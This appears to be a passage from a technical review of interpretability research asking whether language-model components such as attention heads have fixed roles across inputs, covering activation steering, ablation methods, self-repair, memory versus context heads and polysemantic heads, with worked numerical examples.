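
In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) tested which layers to steer, using yes/no questions about six personality traits. In Aya-Expanse-8B, steering every question at the same three layers, chosen by an existing method, lowered the average probability of the trait-consistent answer on three of the six traits, by 5.6 to 9.1 percentage points. Each average covers only 17 to 32 questions, because it excludes those where the model was already almost certain of that answer. Choosing the best three of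 the 32 layers separately for each question raised the probability on all six traits. Choosing the best layers for each question can't do worse than using the same layers for every question, so the improvement alone is weak evidence that questions need different layers.

Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a small network to rank the layers from the prompt alone, and it recovered 93% of the best possible gain on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 66% on Aya. In most comparisons, a much simpler rule did about as well or better. It predicts whether the trait-consistent answer is "Yes" or "No" and uses one fixed set of three layers for each. A good part of the apparent variation from question to question was therefore a difference between "Yes" questions and "No" questions.

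Braun and colleagues also looked for the cause in the vector itself, comparing it with the activation differences of the individual training pairs that it averages. On datasets where those differences pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and backfired less often. Where they were scattered, the average didn't represent any consistent change. Braun (2026) argues in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that one added vector is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behaviour. If so, many reversals occur because the researchers' vector was a poor match for anything in the model, and are weak evidence that the model's own components have roles that change from input to input.

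Prompts also differ in their activations before steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) classified the prompts on which steering failed to make the target the most likely token. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures, the prompt's activation already pointed away from the steering direction before the intervention. Another 10% to 35% of failures matched successes on all five features the paper measured, so the initial activation doesn't explain every failure.

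Steering's effect on a single input seems harder to predict outside multiple choice. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, steered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B towards five behaviours. They tested whether steering's success on an example can be predicted from where its activation lies along the line between the average activations with and without the behaviour. This worked in multiple choice on datasets where the two groups of training activations were well separated, but results in open-ended text were inconsistent between behaviours and models.

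### Studies that report only averages

Other results in the same literature don't show what happens on single inputs. The accuracies that Hundia and colleagues report for each behaviour are averages over 50 test questions. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards sycophancy at the layer their method selected lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.82, a net loss of two correct answers. Steering could have changed two answers from right to wrong, or changed eight from right to wrong and six from wrong to right.

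*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), the widest comparison across models, tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods insert a vector meant to carry a task, such as giving the antonym of a word, so that the model can do the task without examples. The third, DoLa, contrasts the token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 26% to 32% but lowered that of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%.

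These figures show that a method's average effect differs between models. Within each model, the average could come from a similar effect on every input or from large effects in opposite directions that partly cancel out.

### Features and the whole vocabulary

The studies described so far reduce each effect to one number. Two studies of sparse autoencoder features instead recorded the change in every token's logit and tested whether this vector of changes points in the same direction on different inputs.

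In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) sampled 300 features in each of four models and added each feature's direction to the residual stream in many contexts. Duan measured consistency as the absolute cosine between the effect in one context and the average effect, which is 1 if the two lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. In tests on new contexts, the groups of features that Duan compared averaged 0.80 to 0.88 in Pythia-70M, 0.54 to 0.61 in GPT-2 small, and about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. At a cosine of 0.2, 4% of the effect's squared length lies along the average direction.

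The four experiments can't show whether model size itself makes features less consistent, because they also differed in their autoencoders and in how much of the network came after the intervention. By the models' layer counts, the added direction passed through one further layer in Pythia, four in GPT-2 small, 13 in Gemma and 15 in Llama. Consistency would fall in roughly this order if the context could change the outcome at each further layer.

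Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed features instead of adding them. They tested features from three autoencoders trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, using up to 64 contexts per feature. Of the features involved in recalling which country a city is in, 10,632 had enough data to analyze. For 25 of these, the feature's effects pointed in a single direction across contexts. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the autoencoder, had effects confined to a few dimensions. The researchers also selected 239 features that were active in nearly all examples of tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Only three of those had a single direction, and most fitted none of the patterns tested.

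This is a stricter test than asking whether an effect keeps its sign. As Hoang and colleagues point out, copying "apple" and copying "car" require changes to different logits. A feature that helped the model copy the right word on every input would raise the logit difference each time, but its effects across the vocabulary would still look inconsistent. The features for in-context tasks do affect the output. In one autoencoder, removing nine of them together lowered accuracy on a task of matching words to labels from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

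## How much of the variation comes from the measurement

Part of the variation between inputs comes from the experimenter's choices rather than from the component. The effect measured on a single input depends on the value that replaces the component's output, where in the code the replacement happens, and the output measure. Ratio scores also depend on the choice of denominator. The effect also depends on how later layers respond to the replacement, and researchers disagree about whether that response is an artefact.

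### The replacement value

Zero, mean and resample ablation can rank the same components differently because they remove different information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this with Tracr models, which are tiny transformers compiled from a written program, so researchers know the correct mechanism in advance. One of these models outputs, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head uses only the token positions from one of its incoming edges. Those positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation of the edge puts back the same information and doesn't change the output. Zero ablation deletes the positions, so by that measure the edge is essential.

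Earlier researchers defined the true circuit by zero ablation, then tested three automatic search methods based on resampling. The methods seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by resampling instead, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only relative to an ablation method.

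The same sensitivity appears in trained models. Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% for the indirect object circuit by mean-ablating heads at particular token positions. Resample ablation gave lower scores, and ablating edges instead of heads gave much higher ones, with a median well over 100%. The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the mean.

A further problem is that the same replacement value can be a different intervention on each input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single attribute, and measured how strongly each model favoured the right verdict. If a component has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, they define the dose of a replacement value $v$ as

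$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint between its own value and its partner's, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Suppose a neuron pushes towards "true" in proportion to its activation and has the activations below on two pairs of statements, with a mean of 3.75 over all four statements.

| Statement | Activation | Dose of zero ablation | Dose of mean ablation | Dose of a swap with the partner |
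|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, true | 3 | −2 | +1.75 | −1 |
| Pair 1, false | 1 | +2 | −1.75 | −1 |
| Pair 2, true | 6 | −11 | −3.5 | −1 |
| Pair 2, false | 5 | +11 | +3.5 | −1 |

A dose above +1 strengthens the push towards the right verdict, so the neuron's measured effect is negative. Zero ablation therefore gives a positive effect on both true statements and a negative effect on both false ones. Mean ablation also gives two negative effects, but on a different two statements. The swap gives a positive effect on all four. The same neuron distinguishes true from false in the same way in both pairs, so these changes of sign come from the choice of replacement.

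The doses for pair 2 are large because its two activations are close together. Ahmad and colleagues point out that mean ablation is roughly neutral on average in a balanced dataset but not for each pair, and that pairs with little contrast get the largest doses. The swap isn't the only correct choice, since it measures only what the neuron contributes to telling the two statements apart. Zero ablation also removes whatever the neuron writes for both statements.

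### Where the ablation happens

Some experiments measure the effect of something other than the component they name. Each attention head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The attention layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies the list by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes the heads together. To remove one head, a researcher has to zero its 64 numbers before this multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed 64 numbers after the multiplication, which removes part of every head's contribution.

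Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. The input is four words followed by the first three again, and the model has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. Anyone comparing published roles for the same head would have to rule out this kind of error first.

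### Measures with no room to move

GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying examples correctly and none of the arithmetic questions that Huang used as a comparison. Accuracy on a single input is either 0 or 1. If the model is always wrong, a head's effect (accuracy with the head intact minus accuracy with it ablated) can only be 0 or −1, so no head can appear to help. If the model is always right, the effect can only be 0 or +1, so no head can appear to hurt on some inputs and help on others. A study that measured accuracy on a task the model always gets right would therefore find that every head's direction holds across inputs, regardless of the heads' actual roles.

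The log probability of the right answer doesn't have this problem, because it can rise or fall on every input. With this measure and the corrected code, Huang averaged each head's effect over 100 copying examples and then over another 100. The two rankings of the 144 heads were nearly the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.974 (1 means an identical order).

### Why a stable ranking doesn't need stable effects

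A ranking this stable is compatible with effects that vary a great deal from one input to the next, because averaging over 100 inputs removes most of the random variation. Suppose that a head's effect on an input is its average effect plus an independent deviation with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the average effects of different heads have standard deviation $\tau$. If one measures all heads on two separate sets of $n$ inputs, the expected correlation between the two sets of averages is

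$$r_n = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

Setting $r_{100} = 0.974$ gives $\sigma \approx 1.6\,\tau$, so a single head's effect would vary more between inputs than the average effects vary between heads. The correlation between two single inputs would be $r_1 \approx 0.27$. Under these assumptions, the effects on one sentence would only weakly predict the effects on the next, although the averages hardly change. This is only an illustration, since the formula is for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations, and real heads differ in how much their effects vary.

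Huang's results also contain more direct evidence of variation. The five heads that ranked highest on the first 100 examples had a mean effect of 0.412 on the second 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.353 to 0.474. An interval that wide from 100 inputs implies a standard deviation of about 0.31 between inputs, or a coefficient of variation of about 0.75. Averaging over the five heads can only smooth out differences between inputs, so at least one of the heads must vary at least that much.

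The effect is real, since ablating sets of five random heads had an average effect of only 0.029. But it's unclear whether these heads matter especially for copying. Their effect was larger on copying than on arithmetic, but the gap wasn't reliably bigger than for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a rerun with 500 examples per task). Huang used only zero ablation, so the ranking might also change if the heads' outputs were replaced with something other than zeros.

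### Division by a small number

Miller and colleagues also measured the percentage of the model's logit difference that the indirect object circuit recovers on each sentence. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the sentences, was as wide as 50 percentage points, and a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual sentences.

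A score of 20,000% doesn't require a wildly wrong circuit. If the model's logit difference on a sentence is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the ratio is 200. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the extreme scores usually arise in this way. They measured unfaithfulness,

$$U = \left| 1 - \frac{Q_C}{Q_N} \right|$$

where $Q_N$ is the change in the full network's output measure when the input switches from the counterfactual to the original, and $Q_C$ is the same change for the circuit.

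Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit of about 826 edges on each example of a subject-verb agreement template in GPT-2 small, to rule out the possibility that scores varied because a circuit built from averaged scores suits some inputs better than others. The scores still varied widely, with low unfaithfulness on most examples but about 20 on one. Examples with high unfaithfulness tended to have a small $|Q_N|$. They also tended to have a smaller absolute gap $|Q_C - Q_N|$, so their high scores did not reflect a larger difference between the circuit and the model.

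It remains to explain why the ratio gets worse on weak inputs if the gap shrinks too. Wu and colleagues attribute this to what they call selective contribution scaling. When the model's behaviour is stronger on one input than on another, the most important edges contribute much more, while the many minor edges contribute only slightly more. A circuit of fixed size keeps the important edges, so it captures most of the total on a strong input and much less of it on a weak one. Suppose that a network has five edges whose contributions simply add up, and that the circuit consists of the largest two:

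| Input | Two largest edges | Three other edges | Full model | Circuit | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.40, 0.30 | −0.03, −0.03, −0.02 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Weak | 0.04, 0.03 | −0.02, −0.02, −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 6 |

The two largest edges are ten times as large on the strong input as on the weak one, and the other three are a third larger. The circuit is slightly closer to the full model on the weak input, but its unfaithfulness is 46 times as high there as on the strong input.

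The example also shows why it matters whether one averages before or after dividing. The circuit recovers 113% of the model's behaviour on one input and 700% on the other, which averages to about 406%. Adding up the behaviour before dividing gives 0.77/0.63, or 122%. Wang and colleagues averaged first to get their 87%, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they averaged the percentages. Wu and colleagues recommend averaging first so that inputs on which the model shows almost none of the behaviour count for little, but overshoots and undershoots can then cancel. Reporting the absolute gap on each input would avoid both problems.

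Wu and colleagues call the variation between inputs "largely benign". This seems right for the scores in the thousands but less convincing for the rest. A few outliers can't produce an interquartile range of 50 points, because that range leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores. And when an input's two answers are nearly tied, even a small gap can change which one the circuit ranks higher.

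A good score on one input is also weak evidence, because a circuit can match the model on one input by coincidence. The example with the worst unfaithfulness scored 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges and around 80 with a larger one.

The exact edge effects that Méloux and colleagues measured are differences, not ratios, so division by a small number can't explain their spread. It does affect the coefficient of variation, which divides by a component's average effect and so becomes very large when that average is close to zero.

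### Later layers that compensate

When researchers remove a head, later components often change their own outputs in ways that partly restore the model's output. This is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues noticed it in 2022, when they ablated the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small and other heads began to copy the name instead. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in 2023 after ablating whole layers, and called it the Hydra effect.

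Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from narrow tasks to ordinary text and from layers to single heads. They started from a head's direct effect, which is the amount that its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through any later component. Self-repair is the difference between the actual change in that logit and the change in the direct effect:

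$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 directly and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers, but its amount varied greatly from token to token, even for one head. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit when the head was removed. On some tokens, later components overcompensated, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. The head's measured effect on that input was then negative, even though its direct effect favoured the correct token.

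Part of the compensation involves no component at all. Before turning the residual stream into logits, the model divides it by a scaling factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to some $S'$ and everything that remains gets scaled up:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

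Suppose that the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.25 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.255 = +0.045, so the head appears harmful. The problem is much smaller for the logit difference. If the difference is 4 and the head adds 0.25 to it, rescaling restores only 0.08, and removing the head changes the difference by 0.08 − 0.255 = −0.175.

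The size of this effect depends on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda examined a head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The scaling factor fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. When only this rescaling came after a head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even where the head's direct effect was positive. Averaged over many layers, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication.

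Some of the remaining compensation comes from neurons that partly cancel what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to it by adding −0.7, removing the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons that do this vary with the input. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens on which later components compensated most for one head in Pythia-160M, and listed the ten neurons that contributed most on each. No neuron was among the ten on more than 16% of the tokens.

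### Is compensation an artefact?

The variation may be an artefact of ablation, which can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Training does not prepare the network for such states, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was a purposeful mechanism. The rescaling result made them more cautious, and they suggest that many other instances of self-repair may also be side effects of unnatural activations. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor fixed.

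The case against is that much of the compensation seems to come from connections that are active in the undamaged network. Ahmad and colleagues tested this by varying the dose. In each of their four models, they found one or two neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the true/false verdict. They set these core neurons to a range of doses and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the right verdict. The contribution was close to a straight line,

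$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope for each direction $r$. If a backup switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Instead, lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted at three doses predicted two further doses well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Of the 81 directions, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A direction with a negative slope works against the core neurons' signal in the intact model, and works against it less as the signal weakens. What looks like repair is then the release of an opposition that was there all along.

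If this is right, compensation varies between inputs partly because the dose does, and the table above shows how much the dose can vary. However, the lines were fitted to averages over hundreds of statement pairs, so the slope could still differ between pairs. The experiments also covered only one task and used directions chosen for weights that promote or suppress words related to truth. The linear pattern held only for doses between −1 and +1, the range between the activations on the two statements.

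Layers also oppose each other without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they scaled one layer's contribution up or down, the next layer's opposition grew or shrank almost linearly. The pattern appeared only later in training, so it isn't built into the architecture. It also varies with the token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 layers were clearly opposed by the next one at a line break, compared with 7.6 at the word "sustainability". They found no such pattern in GPT-2, so this pattern can't explain the backup heads that Wang and colleagues discovered there.

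Other evidence only partly fits the idea of a released opposition. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed ten retrieval heads one at a time. As more were removed, the heads that normally suppress copying did so less and less until they had almost stopped, as expected if suppression depends on there being something to suppress. Backup heads also contributed more after the removal. But when the retrieval heads stayed in place and only their direct input to selected later heads was cut, the backup heads' contribution hardly changed or fell slightly. Whatever the backup heads respond to must therefore reach them at least partly through other components.

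Much of the disagreement is about which quantity a role should describe. Suppose a head directly adds 1 to the logit difference on two inputs, and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7 on the first and −1.2 on the second. The head's direct effect is +1 on both inputs, but its total effect is +0.3 on the first and −0.2 on the second. This reversal is a fact about the network, and anyone predicting the effect of removing the head needs to know it, but it isn't evidence that the head itself does anything different on the second input.

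Varying the strength of the intervention can help distinguish the two cases. If compensation grows smoothly while the component's output stays within its natural range, it probably reflects how the network normally works. Compensation that appears only under zero ablation, or only when the intervention is extremely strong, is more likely to be an artefact.

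## Components that reverse their effect or do several jobs

A head may lack a fixed role because it pushes towards an answer on some inputs and against it on others, or because it takes part in unrelated computations, such as continuing a numbered list and completing an acronym. A head can have either property without the other. In copy suppression, for example, a head always lowers the logit of whatever word it attends to, which helps when that word is wrong and hurts when it is right. A head with two unrelated jobs can raise the logit of the correct answer in both.

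### Memory heads and context heads

The clearest reported reversal comes from research on how models answer when the prompt contradicts a fact they learned in training. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. A model can answer "Warsaw" from memory or "London" from the prompt. On 200 such prompts, in batches of five, they calculated how much each head directly added to the logit of one city relative to the other. The heads' roles varied between batches, but some heads consistently promoted the memorized city and others the city in the prompt. Yu and colleagues called these memory heads and in-context heads.

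They then picked a memory head in Pythia-1.4B, head 15.7, and multiplied its output by −0.7, reversing its contribution. On the full set of 62,992 prompts, the share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and the share taken from memory fell from 43% to 4%. But on a dataset of facts from many fields, the same intervention made both kinds of answer rarer and invalid answers more common. The head's weights mostly promote geographical words, so the researchers concluded that it carries knowledge of one field, not a general preference for the truth.

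Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) sorted heads on a larger scale in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They labelled the top 5% of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads on one score as memory heads and the top 5% on another as context heads, and suggested that the two kinds play "mutually exclusive" roles when memory and the prompt conflict. To make a model favour one source, they zeroed the heads that worked against it. Averaged over eight models, this raised the share of answers from memory from 50% to 94%, or the share from the prompt from 50% to 89%. Other researchers have kept the two categories. For example, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, a 2025 study of vision-language models, identifies 20 heads that favour stored knowledge and 20 that favour the image.

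### The same heads with a more persuasive prompt

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether such labels hold when the false statement gets more support. They asked Gemma, a small open model from Google, for the capitals of about 200 countries. Gemma gave the true capital 94% of the time with no false statement, 15% after one false sentence (for example, that the capital of France is Beijing), and 1% after a short passage that elaborated on the false claim (for example, by praising Beijing as the heart of France).

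For the questions Gemma could answer from memory, they zeroed one head at a time and measured the average change in the probability of each answer. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer after a single false sentence. A positive number means the intact head lowered the probability of that answer.

| Change in the probability of | Without head 8.0 | Without head 15.6 | Without head 9.3 | Without head 13.5 |
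|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's answer, after one sentence | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Prompt's answer, after the passage | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| True answer, after one sentence | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| True answer, after the passage | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

After one sentence, all four heads favour memory over the prompt. Confusingly, Li and colleagues call them context heads, because removing them makes the model follow the context. After the passage, heads 8.0 and 15.6 still favour memory, but heads 9.3 and 13.5 favour the prompt.

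These averages are enough to refute the direction claim for heads 9.3 and 13.5, because an average change of +0.13 requires at least one prompt with a positive change, and an average of −0.17 requires at least one with a negative change. We can't tell from the averages how many prompts of each kind go against the majority.

The reversal is also hard to explain as a side effect of the method. Selection alone wouldn't turn +0.13 into −0.17, although heads picked for their large changes in one condition tend to have smaller changes in another. A loss of certainty probably doesn't explain the reversal either. If zeroing a head only made the model less certain, it would lower the leading answer and raise the runner-up. Gemma gave the true capital so rarely that the prompt's answer was probably in the lead in both conditions, but removing head 9.3 lowered that answer in only one.

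The cause is less clear. Li and colleagues attribute the change to what the heads receive from earlier layers, but their measurements can't distinguish this from another possibility, that head 9.3 writes the same output both times and the 16 layers after it use that output in opposite ways.

The passage is more coherent than the single sentence, but it is also longer and ends with an explicit question. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) measured how such differences affect a model's answers, though not its individual heads. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of answers from the prompt from 29% to 93%. A coherent passage had an effect in the same direction on all 31 models they tested, but irrelevant prose did not, and in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models it lowered the share by up to 39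 percentage points. Changing only the wording of the question could change the share of answers from memory by as much as 95 points. Gemma wasn't among the 31 models, so head 9.3 may still be responding to length or format and not to how persuasive the passage is.

Li and colleagues also removed whole attention blocks and MLPs. Removing almost any one of these lowered the probability of the true capital when there was no false statement and raised it after the passage. Removing the attention block raised that probability in all three conditions in six of the 26 layers, removing the MLP did so in one layer, and removing both did so in none.

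Part of this pattern comes from the measure. The researchers kept only questions that Gemma answered correctly, so without a false statement the true answer started with a high probability and had more room to fall than to rise. After the passage, it started at about 0.03 and could hardly fall. The counts are therefore weaker evidence of reversal than the results for the four heads, for which the table includes both answers.

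There is also evidence that many heads keep their direction. Jin and colleagues chose heads using single false sentences, then removed those heads on prompts where another model had rewritten the sentence as a longer document. In GPT-2 XL, this raised the share of answers from memory from 47% to 93%, which would be surprising if half of the important heads had reversed. The two results may be compatible, because the documents were much less persuasive than the passages Li and colleagues used. With no heads removed, GPT-2 XL answered from memory 59% of the time after a single sentence and still 47% of the time after a document.

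### Why helpful removals don't add up

If every head had a fixed direction and the heads acted independently, removing several that favour the prompt should help memory more than removing one. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the true capital after the passage, and then removed them together on new examples:

| Heads removed | Probability of the true answer |
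|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Top 1 | 0.12 |
| Top 3 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.14 |

Removing each of these heads alone had helped, but when the researchers removed them one after another, further removals began to do harm somewhere between the third head and the tenth. This is probably because the earlier removals change the residual stream that a later head reads, so that head no longer does what it did when the researchers ranked it.

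They illustrate this with a transformer of two layers and one head per layer, which has to do two tasks. In one, it recalls a stored fact about a subject. In the other, it copies the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, as an induction head does. The first head marks each position with the word before it. The second head uses these marks to find the word to copy, but it also attends to the subject and writes the stored fact about it. When a prompt contains both a word to copy and a subject, the second head's output favours the stored fact if

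$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and the copied word if the inequality goes the other way. Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the head attends to the word to copy and to the subject, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it writes the copied word and the fact. With $C_1 = 3$, $C_2 = 2$ and $C_3 = C_4 = 1$, the comparison is about 20 to 7, so the model copies.

Removing either head stops the copying, so a search that removes one head at a time would label both as context heads. But when only the first head is removed, the second cannot find the word to copy and recalls the fact instead. Removing both heads stops the recall too. The second head's weights are the same throughout, and the first head's output determines whether it copies or recalls.

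The construction proves that such a head can exist. Li and colleagues also prove that training can produce one, but only with a simpler form of attention and the first layer already in place. Whether heads 9.3 and 13.5 work this way is an open question.

Their remedy, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), uses just four examples to select only heads for which scaling the output up or down helps, or at least does no harm, in all three conditions. It then runs the model twice, saving the selected heads' outputs in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. In the toy model, this subtracts what the second head wrote while it was still copying and leaves the recalled fact unchanged.

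This raised Gemma's average accuracy after a misleading passage from 0.2% to 73.4% across six kinds of fact. A version with the same selection but only one run reached 52.7%. The researchers selected the heads using only facts about capitals, but the method also worked for athletes' sports, books' authors and companies' headquarters. So Gemma seems to contain heads that push the same way across all three kinds of prompt and are strong enough to control the answer. But the group's success doesn't prove that each head keeps its direction on every prompt, and a selection that discards inconsistent heads can't show how common those heads are.

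### Heads with several jobs

A component that takes part in several unrelated computations is polysemantic. The standard example among attention heads in full-sized language models is the successor head. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found these heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They read a word from an ordered series and promote the next one, so "Monday" gives "Tuesday" and "first" gives "second". The researchers identified them from their weights, by passing each word through the head's writing matrix and checking whether the next word in the series scored higher than the others.

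They then studied the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0, on ordinary text. They took 128 passages of 512 tokens, replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average, and collected the positions where this made the prediction worse. Continuing a series accounted for 38% of the head's reduction in loss at these positions. The head also helped the model complete acronyms, such as the abbreviation in brackets after an organisation's full name. In other cases it promoted a later number in the series instead of the next one, or copied an earlier word. The remaining behaviour, which fitted none of these categories, accounted for 29% of the reduction.

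This is good evidence that head 12.0 contributes to more than one task, because the researchers found the acronyms by intervening on the head in natural text rather than by designing a test for them. It's weaker evidence that the head has exactly two or four jobs, because the categories come from rules the researchers wrote, and Gould and colleagues point out that the tasks can overlap. For example, "The First Limited Corporation" could lead to "Second" or "FLC".

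Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated how many attention heads do several jobs. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention output of each layer of GPT-2 small. The attention output they used has a separate section for each head, so they could measure what share of a feature's direction lies in each head's section. For each head, they took the ten features with the highest shares and judged by eye whether all ten were closely related. All ten were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

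The test is weak for such a strong conclusion, because one odd feature among ten is enough to make a head count as polysemantic. The researchers could make sense of only about 80% of the features they sampled from these autoencoders. They also acknowledge that they may have missed patterns visible only at a more abstract level, in which case the true proportion of polysemantic heads would be lower. In addition, the share of a feature's direction that belongs to a head doesn't show whether the feature affects the model's predictions.

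Only one head, 10.2, was tested by ablation. It had features for copying digits from earlier in the text and for completing web addresses. On artificial datasets for the two tasks, ablating it raised the loss more than ablating any other head in layer 10 did. This confirms that head 10.2 has two uses, but the evidence for the other 129 heads comes from inspection alone.

Polysemantic heads also make ablation harder to interpret. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out, removing such a head disrupts all of its functions at once, so the result shows that the head matters but not what it does.

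### A census of one model's heads

In the largest survey so far of where heads read, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on 100 stretches of text from four novels. It sorted this attention into twelve operations by target, such as the previous token, the tokens two to eight back, an earlier occurrence of the current word, or the matching quotation mark. It left out the 60% of attention that went to sinks, which are tokens such as the beginning-of-text marker that heads attend to when they have nothing to contribute.

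For the median head, the most common operation received only 23% of the remaining attention. Oskin classed 1,005 heads as diffuse, 18 as mixed and one as nearly pure, and concluded that every head runs several operations at once.

The result depends heavily on how finely one divides the operations. When Oskin merged the twelve into four families, 191 heads came out as nearly pure, and all of them attended to nearby text. Several of the original operations are just ranges of distance, so a head that follows one smooth rule can spread its attention over all of them. Suppose a head attends to each of the previous 64 tokens in inverse proportion to its distance. It puts 21% of its attention on the previous token, 36% on tokens two to eight back, 14% on tokens 9 to 16 back and 29% on the rest. No operation gets more than 36%, even though one rule describes everything the head attends to.

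The shares also pool all positions in the text. A head that reads the previous token at one position and copies from a distant one at the next would look the same as a head that does a little of both every time. The census therefore doesn't show whether heads do several things at once or one at a time. It also doesn't cover what the heads write or whether it affects the output, because Oskin didn't ablate any of them.

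Other results in the same census suggest that a head can have a steady speciality even when its attention is diffuse. Oskin looked for the 16 heads that retrieve most of the useful information from distant text, which they do by attending to an earlier occurrence of the current word. Separate searches on two halves of the novels had 13 of the 16 heads in common. A rule that predicted the word following the attended occurrence also matched the model's predictions better than similar rules that ignored attention.

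### Does a longer description restore a fixed role?

One could still describe a head that does A on some inputs and B on others as having a fixed role, "A on these inputs and B on those". Such a description can be made long enough to fit any set of observations, so it explains something only if it also holds on new inputs. To test that, one must be able to tell which group an input belongs to before measuring the head's effect.

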